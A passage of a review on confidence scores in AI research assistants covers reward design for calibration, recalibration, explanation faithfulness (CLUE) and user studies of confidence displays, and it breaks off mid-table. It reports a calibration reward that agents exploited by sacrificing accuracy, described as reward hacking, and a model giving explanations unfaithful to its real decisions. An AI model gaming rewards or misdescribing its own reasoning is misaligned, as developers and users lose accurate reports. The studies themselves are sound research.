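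ForecastBench, a separate comparison, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from elite human forecasters by July 2026. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The leading system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, much like a deep research agent with an extra step for estimating probabilities.

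These scores reward both calibration and discrimination, so they don't show that the bots are perfectly calibrated. But the bots' developers learn within months whether each event happened, and they can use the results to adjust their systems. Developers of research assistants mostly can't do this, because questions such as whether napping improves memory in people over 65 aren't resolved on a fixed date.

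A general model can do much worse without such a system around it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models' predictions of scientific developments in three formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.014 on multiple-choice questions, but more than 0.2 on date predictions and yes-or-no questions. All the models were overconfident in those two formats. A company therefore has to test its scores on the kind of answer that users will see, even within one field.

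### Training a model to state better confidence

Training usually rewards a model for correct answers and ignores its confidence. Xuan and colleagues instead trained search agents with rewards that depended on both. They first tried a reward that subtracts a Brier penalty:

R = c − λ(q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The plain version, from earlier research, uses λ = 1.

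Its flaw is that a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong one. The agent therefore has little reason to try on hard questions. If it has a 20% chance of being right and honestly states 0.2, its average reward is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) − 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.04. Writing nonsense and stating zero confidence would earn 0, which is almost as good. With λ = 1/3, an honest attempt earns about 0.15 on average, which gives the agent more reason to try.

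The other reward, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, treats correct and wrong answers separately:

- Correct answer: R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- Wrong answer: R = −β₂q²

A correct answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. In the same example, with β₁ and β₂ both equal to 1, an honest attempt earns 0.24 on average. The two values also affect the confidence the agent learns to report. If they are equal, it earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating only 33%.

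The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The plain Brier reward produced by far the best ECE and AUROC but cut accuracy almost in half, so a company that looked only at those two measures would have chosen the worst agent. Xuan and colleagues interpret this result as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

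The margin-separated reward reduced calibration error while maintaining accuracy. Its largest improvement was on a set of factual questions that the agents had not trained on, where ECE fell by 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192. The agents had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but they were also better calibrated than the ordinary agents when they used a commercial web search. For one of the three models, however, AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.765 in the web search test.

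Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and only on short answers and mathematics, so the method may work differently in a large model that writes reports. With an ECE of 0.303, the scores are also still far too poorly calibrated to show to users as percentages. *CALIBER* (2026) offers some further evidence that calibration training carries over to other subjects. It trained models on mathematics and achieved lower ECE than the best comparable method on science and trivia questions.

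### Recalibrating scores after training

Recalibration makes a model's scores more accurate without changing the model itself. In the example with 20 claims, the developer learned that claims scored 0.9 were correct 70% of the time and claims scored 0.6 were correct 50% of the time. The tool can now display 0.7 and 0.5 instead. The ECE on the 20 claims falls from 0.15 to 0, and the Brier score falls from 0.255 to 0.23. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the claims doesn't change.

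Real scores take many values, so the developer needs a curve that also covers the numbers in between. Common methods include:

- **Platt scaling** converts a score p into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculates a new score, 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b)). For the 20 claims, a = 0.47 and b = −0.19 fit exactly. A new claim with a score of 0.8 would then get 0.61.
- **Temperature scaling** only divides the log-odds by a number T. This pulls every score towards 0.5 if T is greater than 1. With T = 2.6, 0.9 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.54, so one number can't correct both groups perfectly.
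- **Isotonic regression** fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data, because it easily follows chance variation in a small sample.

The developer should then test the new scores on different claims, because an ECE of 0 on the claims used to fit the curve is no evidence that the curve works on others.

Recalibration suits a score that ranks claims well but gives the wrong percentages, as the agents' stated confidence does in *BrowseConf* and in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). If the score barely separates right claims from wrong ones, recalibration will mostly move all scores towards the overall accuracy.

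The method needs claims that experts have marked as right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites research in which 50 marked examples from a new area were enough to restore most of the calibration. Fifty examples may be enough to fit a curve with one or two parameters, but they are too few to check the result closely, since dividing them into five groups leaves only ten per group. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check a claim against its source, checking 400 claims takes 100 hours. Guessing the correction instead of fitting it takes less work but is less effective. When Xuan and colleagues applied a fixed temperature of 1.5 to their ordinary 3-billion-parameter agent, its ECE on Natural Questions fell only from 0.528 to 0.500.

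A correction can fail when the tool moves to a new field, as the cutoff in conformal filtering can. Suppose a developer sets the correction curve on nutrition questions, where claims with a score of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, and then opens the tool to historians. If 92% of the history claims with a score of 0.9 are right, the original score was close to correct, and the corrected score of 0.7 is far too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found a similar problem in image recognition: recalibration worked well on images similar to those used to set it, but on severely altered images it sometimes left models worse calibrated than they were without it.

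A change in question difficulty can be enough to make a calibrated score inaccurate. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the relationship between confidence and success changes when the overall success rate changes. If users start asking harder questions, answers scored 0.7 may be right only 50% of the time, even though the model and the correction are the same.

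A new version of the model can have a similar effect. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested a separate calibration model on language models other than the one it had learned from. The calibration model usually still helped, but less consistently on later versions of a model whose training had changed how it reasoned about its confidence. A developer who replaces the language model in a research assistant should therefore check the old correction on a new sample before relying on it.

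*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that collecting new marks for every setting can be costly. To limit the cost, a company can have experts mark a small random sample of recent claims every month, and a larger one only when the scores start to diverge from the measured accuracy. While it waits for the larger sample, it can hide the percentages and use the scores only to suggest which claims to check first, since their order often remains useful after the percentages become inaccurate.

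## Explaining how a score was reached

When scores are well calibrated, about 60% of the claims scored at 60% turn out to be right. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the doubt about a particular claim comes from a trial that contradicts it or from a limited search. The explanation should state the source of the doubt.

### What the explanation should contain

Suppose a research assistant gives a score of 60% to the claim that a daily afternoon nap improves memory in people over 65. It found three trials. Trial A (48 people) and trial B (72 people) found an improvement, and trial C (120 people) found none. The table shows one way to explain the score. (The trials, the score and the explanation are invented.)

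| Part | What the reader sees | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | 60% is the chance that a later systematic review will support the claim. Reviews supported 120 of 200 earlier claims with a raw score between 0.6 and 0.7. | Program |
| Inputs and weights | Trial results 0.50 × 0.5, match with cited passages 0.90 × 0.3, agreement between repeated answers 0.70 × 0.2. Raw score: 0.66. | Program |
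| Passages that raised it | Trial A: "Nappers recalled more words." Trial B: "Recall improved in the nap group." | Model selects, program copies |
| Passage that lowered it | Trial C: "We found no difference in recall." | Model selects, program copies |
| Search details | 2 December 2026, four queries, open-access papers only, 31 papers read | Program |
| What would change it | Another trial with 120 people would move the score to 68% if it found an improvement and to 48% if it didn't. | Program |
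| Comment | Trial C tested memory after six months, which may be why it found no effect. | Model |

The first input is 0.50 because half of the 240 participants were in trials that found an improvement. The developer would choose the weights by testing them on claims that experts have already marked.

A program can do most of this exactly. It can log the search, multiply the inputs by their weights, and repeat the calculation with one more trial. It can also copy a passage word for word, but a language model has to decide whether the passage counts against the claim. If the model misreads trial C, the program will calculate the score from that mistake, so each passage needs a link that lets the reader check it. The comment in the last row may be a helpful guess, but the score would still be 60% without it, so the tool should label it as an interpretation.

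*AB-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, similarly adds up three weighted signals: the model's own certainty, the match between its answer and the retrieved text, and how sharply the search distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones. A tool built this way could show exactly how much each signal contributed to the score, which isn't possible when the model just states a number on request, because that number has no weights behind it to show.

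Some systems use a calculated score to guide how the model describes its certainty in words. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a program calculates how relevant an answer is to the question and puts the result in the model's instructions, which also include a rule that a low value should reduce the model's confidence. The calculated value is exact, but nobody can see directly how much it influenced the wording.

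A language model can also misdescribe a correct calculation when it puts it into words. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may leave out part of a technical explanation, read too much into it or invent a cause. They recommend restrictive instructions, a fixed output format and a separate check of the result. For the napping claim, the program could fill in every number itself and reject any comment that mentions a trial that isn't in the log.

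### A score that researchers could not see into

Showing the calculation isn't enough if readers can't follow it. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2024) reports interviews with 17 PhD students and recent graduates, mostly social scientists, at one US university. Each participant chose a paper they had recently read, and the interviewers showed them how a prototype scored its replicability from 0 to 100. A higher score meant that a repeat of the study was more likely to produce the same result.

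The prototype extracts 41 features from a paper, including p-values, the sample size and the number of authors. Trading bots then buy and sell shares in the outcome of an imaginary replication, and the final price becomes the score. The developers trained the bots on 446 findings with known replication results.

Users could inspect the decisions of individual bots and compare the paper's features with the values the bots responded to. These details came straight from the calculation, but they didn't answer the participants' questions. One participant couldn't see why the number of authors should matter and thought the tool ignored the study's methods. Another asked whether new papers would score badly just because few people had cited them yet. A third noticed that many bots predicted the replication would succeed and many predicted it would fail, and said, "Without knowing why it's bimodal,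 I would probably trust the results less."

Some participants felt the score matched their own impression of the paper, and nobody rejected the idea outright. But they wanted to know how the developers had trained the system and on how many papers. One asked for typical scores in the field, to tell whether 59 was good. Another wanted "more of a narrative" about the features that stood out, such as a small sample.

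The views of 17 people at one university may not be typical, but the requests are reasonable, and a developer could meet most of them with a few fixed sentences and a comparison table. The narrative is harder to provide. The easiest way is to have a language model write it, but what it writes may have little to do with how the bots arrived at the price.

### CLUE: tracing uncertainty to conflicting passages

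Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried to solve this problem with a method called CLUE. It explains why a language model is uncertain about a claim by pointing to passages that agree or conflict. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and CLUE then works in three steps:

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE calculates the entropy of these probabilities. In an invented case with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats. The maximum for three verdicts is ln 3, or about 1.10.
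2. **Find the passages.** A model's attention weights record how strongly it connects each token with the others. CLUE takes the weights from the part of the final layer that matters most to the verdict, groups closely connected tokens, and turns each group into a pair of text fragments, such as one from the claim and one from the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
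3. **Write the explanation.** CLUE puts the three most important pairs and their labels in the instructions, and the model gives its verdict and explains how the pairs affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards these fragments by sharply reducing the weight of all other text.

The method adds about two seconds to the 15 the model already needs. But it requires access to the model's attention weights, so a company that rents its model from another provider usually can't use it.

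*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a user study with lightly edited CLUE explanations, includes an example. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with a certainty of only 31%. According to the explanation, a headline denying that a professor had said this made the model more certain that the claim was false, but a fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", made it less certain because the words match the claim.

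This explanation helps a reader see that the model may have misinterpreted a quotation that the article was debunking. But it is hard to understand. One participant who saw explanations of this kind called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

### How faithful CLUE's explanations are

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that greatly affect the uncertainty more often than words that hardly affect it. The test produces a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means that explanations mention both kinds equally often.

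The team ran the test on three models, using 600 claims from each of two collections and 12 insertions per claim. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking sites with web articles. For comparison, the team simply asked each model to identify the passages behind its uncertainty and explain them.

| Claims | Model | Plain prompting | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
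|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer | OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer | Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID | OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID | Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With plain prompting, the correlation was negative in all six settings, so the explanations tended to mention the words that changed the uncertainty less. CLUE made every correlation positive, but the highest was only about 0.10. In that setting, whether an explanation mentioned a word accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much the word changed the uncertainty.

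Sun and colleagues estimate that each 0.01 increase in the correlation makes an explanation about one percentage point more likely to mention an influential word than a less influential one. At a correlation of 0.10, explanations might mention 55% of the more influential words and 45% of the less influential ones. This assumes that they mention about half of all inserted words. If they mention only 10%, the same correlation means they mention roughly 13% of the more influential words and 7% of the less influential ones.

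Four of the six results with steering were significant, but with 7,200 insertions per setting, even a correlation of 0.03 can be statistically significant. On HealthVer, which is closer to the work of a research assistant, no correlation exceeded 0.033. On the same claims, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reached 0.18 using CLUE with steering and 0.12 using plain prompting. Future progress may therefore come more from better models than from CLUE itself.

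The test measures the size of a change in uncertainty but not its direction, so an explanation can pass even if it lists a word as raising the model's certainty when the word lowered it. The test also relies on random adjectives, which are an unusual source of doubt. Swapping one study for another would come closer to testing what readers of a literature summary need to know.

Some of CLUE's errors arise before the model writes anything. The team checked 150 pairs of fragments by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague fragment, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", and that GPT-4o had mislabelled 21. The explanations repeated 13 of the mislabelled pairs. Mismatched highlights in PDF tools cause a similar problem for readers.

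Twelve people also ranked explanations of 40 claims. Each claim had one explanation from plain prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. The raters put a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would have done so about 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The average ranks for overall quality were nearly identical, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE and 1.97 for plain prompting, and the raters rarely agreed on overall quality. CLUE is a good design for an explanation, but the evidence that people prefer its output is weak.

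### Whether a model can explain its own confidence

Asking the model why it is 60% confident would be much simpler, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that its explanation would accurately describe how it reached that score. A model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text and has no record of its calculations to consult. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's answer to the original question.

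The evidence is more encouraging than this argument implies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model's explanation, if faithful, should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts, with and without the explanation, how the first would judge a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age.

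The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model predicts 70% of the judgements correctly without the explanations and 77% with them, the explanations reduce its errors by 0.07 / 0.30, or about 23%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

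But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight and killing four men, and swerving and killing four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. That principle sounds reasonable, but it can't have been the whole reason, because the model swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

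These tests covered yes-or-no decisions, not confidence scores. There is some evidence that a model's stated confidence has a basis in its internal activity. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Google's Gemma 3 27B when it states its confidence. They copied the model's internal activity from the line break after one answer to the same position after another. Activity from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence one, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The model had apparently assessed its answer before it reached the request for a rating, and the assessment contained more information than the token probabilities.

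A model may not be able to explain how it reached a confidence score. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in models' written reasoning went with higher confidence in the final answer, and "let check" with lower confidence, the opposite of what most readers would expect. A model that explained a score of 90% by citing only the evidence would leave out any effect of such phrases.

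The phrases' causal effect is less clear. When Ozaki and colleagues told the small model Phi-4 mini to avoid five confidence-raising phrases, its expected calibration error fell from 0.285 to 0.128. Telling it to use the same phrases lowered the error almost as much, to 0.132, so the extra instructions may have had an effect of their own.

A model also has no single internal confidence that an explanation could faithfully describe. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive a model's reasoning sounded with three estimates of its confidence. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on *Humanity's Last Exam*, average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from internal activity, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. The wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness, and only 11% of the answers were right.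 The three estimates use different scales, which explains part of the gap, but a developer still has to state which one a score comes from, because an explanation of one may be wrong for another.

### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people. A more plausible explanation can be less faithful. For a score of 60%, "Two well-designed trials support this claim" is persuasive. "Seven of ten repeated answers agreed, and this input has a weight of 0.2" may be more faithful, but few readers would find it satisfying.

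A developer who chooses explanations by user ratings will tend to get persuasive ones, whether or not they are faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. They argue that an explanation should help people act, but that people can't safely act on an unfaithful one.

CLUE provides only weak evidence of the trade-off. The version with steering was more faithful in all six settings. Raters preferred the simpler version for overall quality but ranked the version with steering higher for helpfulness, both by tiny margins.

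The interviews and the windmill example suggest a compromise. The tool can show one plain sentence built from the largest inputs, such as "The largest of three trials found no effect", and put the full calculation one click away. The sentence leaves things out, but everything in it comes from the calculation. Such explanations may still make people trust an answer too much or too little.

### Changing an input to test an explanation

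A developer can test an explanation by changing one input and checking whether the score and the explanation both change. In the invented example, replacing trial C with a trial of the same size that found an improvement raises the raw score from 0.66 to 0.91. The displayed score should rise too, and the explanation should list the new trial among the reasons for the higher score.

If the score rises but the explanation still describes the evidence as mixed, the explanation leaves out something that affected the score. If the explanation changes but the score doesn't, the trials probably affected the score less than the explanation suggested. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may ignore the text they are given and answer from memory, which would produce this second result.

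The developer also needs to know how much the score varies by chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and even a missing comma can change the result. The developer should run the original version several times, then run it with a few changes that shouldn't matter, such as different punctuation. If these runs produce scores between 56% and 64%, a change of three percentage points after swapping a trial is too small to attribute to the trial.

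The replacement should be realistic. Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed in up to two details, because random edits can produce text that no user would enter. In a literature summary, this means using another published trial instead of inserting stray words into the original.

Changing one input at a time can still miss inputs that affect the score. Suppose a tool caps the score at 60% if any large trial contradicts the claim, and two such trials exist. Removing either one leaves the cap in place, so each trial appears to have no effect. The developer would have to remove both to see the score change.

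Finally, the developer can adapt the prediction test to confidence scores. People read the original claim, its score and the change to the evidence, half of them also read the explanation, and everyone then predicts the new score. If those who read the explanation predict no more accurately than the rest, they learned little from it about how the tool reaches its scores, however convincing they found it.

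## Showing confidence to users

A calibrated score with a faithful explanation is useful only if readers understand and act on it. Experiments suggest that the way a tool displays confidence can affect how much people trust an answer, whether they check it, and sometimes whether they make the right decision.

### Ways to display a score

A developer could show the invented 60% score for the napping claim in several ways. (The wording in the table is also invented.)

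| Format | What the reader might see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "60% confident" | Looks precise even if the score is a rough estimate |
| Label | "Medium confidence" | Readers can't tell where "medium" begins and ends |
| Coloured text | The sentence in orange | Needs a key, and some readers can't distinguish the colours |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but napping seems to improve memory" | People differ in how much doubt they read into the same phrase |
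| Sources alone | Links to three trials | Readers have to judge the evidence themselves |
| Sources with a confidence phrase | The same links and "The trials disagree" | Readers may accept the phrase and never open the links |

The developer also has to decide whether to mark every claim or only the doubtful ones. A summary with 40 percentages would be hard to read. But if the tool marks only three of the 40 claims, readers may assume it has verified the other 37.

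### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied most of these formats through interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and used AI regularly.

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the response was correct. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during their interview.

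These differences affect what a reader does next. If a summary of 20 claims is labeled "85% confident", a reader who takes this as the share of accurate claims will expect about three mistakes and may look for them. A reader who thinks the tool has already checked everything will expect none. The label should therefore state which of the four possible targets the score measures. "85% likely to match the cited paper" is longer than "85% confident" but much harder to misread.

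Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage was still vague if they didn't know how the chatbot had calculated it. Many wanted to know what the score was based on, and to see the sources so they could judge for themselves. They liked short excerpts that showed which part of a source supported a claim. One interviewee suggested putting the less certain parts of a response in bold and asking users to fact-check them.

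The interviewees also found a correct answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable, whereas they saw a wrong answer with high confidence as a serious problem. One said they would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common these views are, but they do show how easily people can misunderstand a confidence score on its own.

In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. Of the 1,000 respondents, only 39 never verified responses and 14 always did. Those who verified responses mostly looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. Such ratings are often unreliable, so people may be right not to ask for them, but many may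 never have thought of asking.

### Six displays compared

In the experiment, each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The response was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Warren and colleagues compared six versions of the screen:

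| Version | What appeared with the response |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | High or low confidence, with the words "Learn more" |
| Confidence bubble | High or low confidence in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source label | Source icons |
| Sources and confidence language | Source icons and a sentence that expressed high or low confidence |

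Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the response was right and rated their trust and overall impression again.

The differences between the displays were small. Before the answer was revealed, trust was highest with the confidence label, followed by the source label. It was lowest with the percentage, the format most interviewees preferred, which scored 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations below the two labels. Source labels also gave people a better overall impression than the bubble, by 0.20 standard deviations. People rated sources with confidence language highest for giving them enough information to judge the response, at 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. The displays did not differ significantly in how accurate people thought the response was, and many ratings were no different from those for the screen without an indicator.

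The level of confidence had a clearer effect on perceived accuracy. Responses marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, the same averages as for correct and incorrect responses. The marking therefore influenced people as much as correctness did, although it contained no information about correctness. The researchers had put high and low confidence on correct and incorrect responses alike, so about half of the responses marked "85%" were wrong.

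After participants learned whether the response was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impression. Correctness mattered far more, with a difference in trust of 1.94 standard deviations between right and wrong responses. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the response was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

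This fading is less discouraging than it sounds, because a confidence score has to help before the reader knows the answer. Readers of a literature summary may never find out whether a claim was true, so their first impression may be the only one they form.

Averaged over right and wrong responses, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Part of the difference may arise because high confidence produced higher ratings at the start. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may be safer, since a confident mistake reduces trust more. But readers who notice that the scores are always too low may learn to ignore them.

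### Explaining the system instead of the score

The interviewees wanted to know what a confidence score was based on, but the experiment could not test whether an explanation would help because participants saw only a static image and could not open the "Learn more" link.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested a very general explanation. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. One group first read a short text, adapted from Google's introduction, about how AI search works and its strengths and weaknesses.

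On average, the text barely changed trust (−0.011 points). It increased trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it said that "high-quality web results" support the answers.

The text was the same for all nine answers, so it could not help anyone decide which answer to doubt. Score explanations may still be useful despite this result, because each one applies to a particular claim.

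### Links raise trust even when they are bad

Another group in the same experiment saw the answers with clickable links, which raised trust by 0.091 points. In some of these answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken link or one to an irrelevant page, and this made no significant difference to trust. People who clicked only on other links would not have noticed the problem. Even so, there is little evidence that people used the links to check the answers.

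In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while for others the citations were all random pages from searches on other people's questions.

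According to the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, so people partly discounted the random ones.

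People checked citations for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), and a check meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from answers without citations. People who checked also tended to report lower trust, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

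ChatGPT wrote each answer before a program searched Google for related pages to cite, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. Readers who saw a plausible web address could easily have assumed that the answer came from that page. A research assistant can reduce this risk by showing the passage that supports each claim, as the interviewees wanted.

### Coloured text

Li and Aral also tested highlighting statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if conflicting evidence was found online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low.

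The second half of this conclusion is doubtful, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and trust was 0.338 points lower for the orange-only answers. If each version appeared about half the time, the two figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points, while green and orange together hardly changed it. The green may have offset most of the effect of the orange. Testing the effect of high confidence properly would require a group that saw only green.

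Highlighting also made people spend about five seconds less on each answer, although a warning would seem likely to slow them down. The researchers had removed all links from the highlighted answers, so people who saw an orange sentence could do little except trust it less.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave people a way to respond to the warning. Their 120 participants used an AI search tool to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery service. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. The tool coloured each measurement green if its token probability was above 50% and red otherwise.

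The first two choices were easy, and people did well with or without colours. In the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement with a low token probability.

| Display | Right choice in the third task | Reliability rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |

Colour-coding the text more than doubled the share of people who chose correctly, mostly because it led them to search again. The red text increased checking mainly in the third task, where checking was needed. Among people who began by asking for a direct comparison of the two vehicles, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a meaningful follow-up question in that task, compared with 5 of 24 in the second task. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did so in either task.

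The reliability ratings didn't differ significantly, so a study that only asked people what they thought of the tool would have missed the benefit.

Checking was unusually effective in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. A second search therefore usually fixed the mistake, whereas in a literature search it may return the same flawed study. More than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong vehicle.

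### Hedged wording

A research assistant can also express its confidence through the text of its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well ordinary AI answers convey the model's confidence. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

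People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' token probabilities. In an invented example from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but someone who reads the explanation estimates 95%.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. This is especially concerning for deep research agents, whose reports can run to many pages.

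Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with wording for low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the token probability, people's estimates became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can therefore convey some of the information in a confidence score to readers. The amount by which people originally overestimated the models' accuracy may be less typical, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, which left a lot of room for overestimation.

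*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw these answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

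People who saw AI answers without hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% of the questions right, at least as good as the other groups, which is not surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

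The main aim of a hedge is to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
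| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

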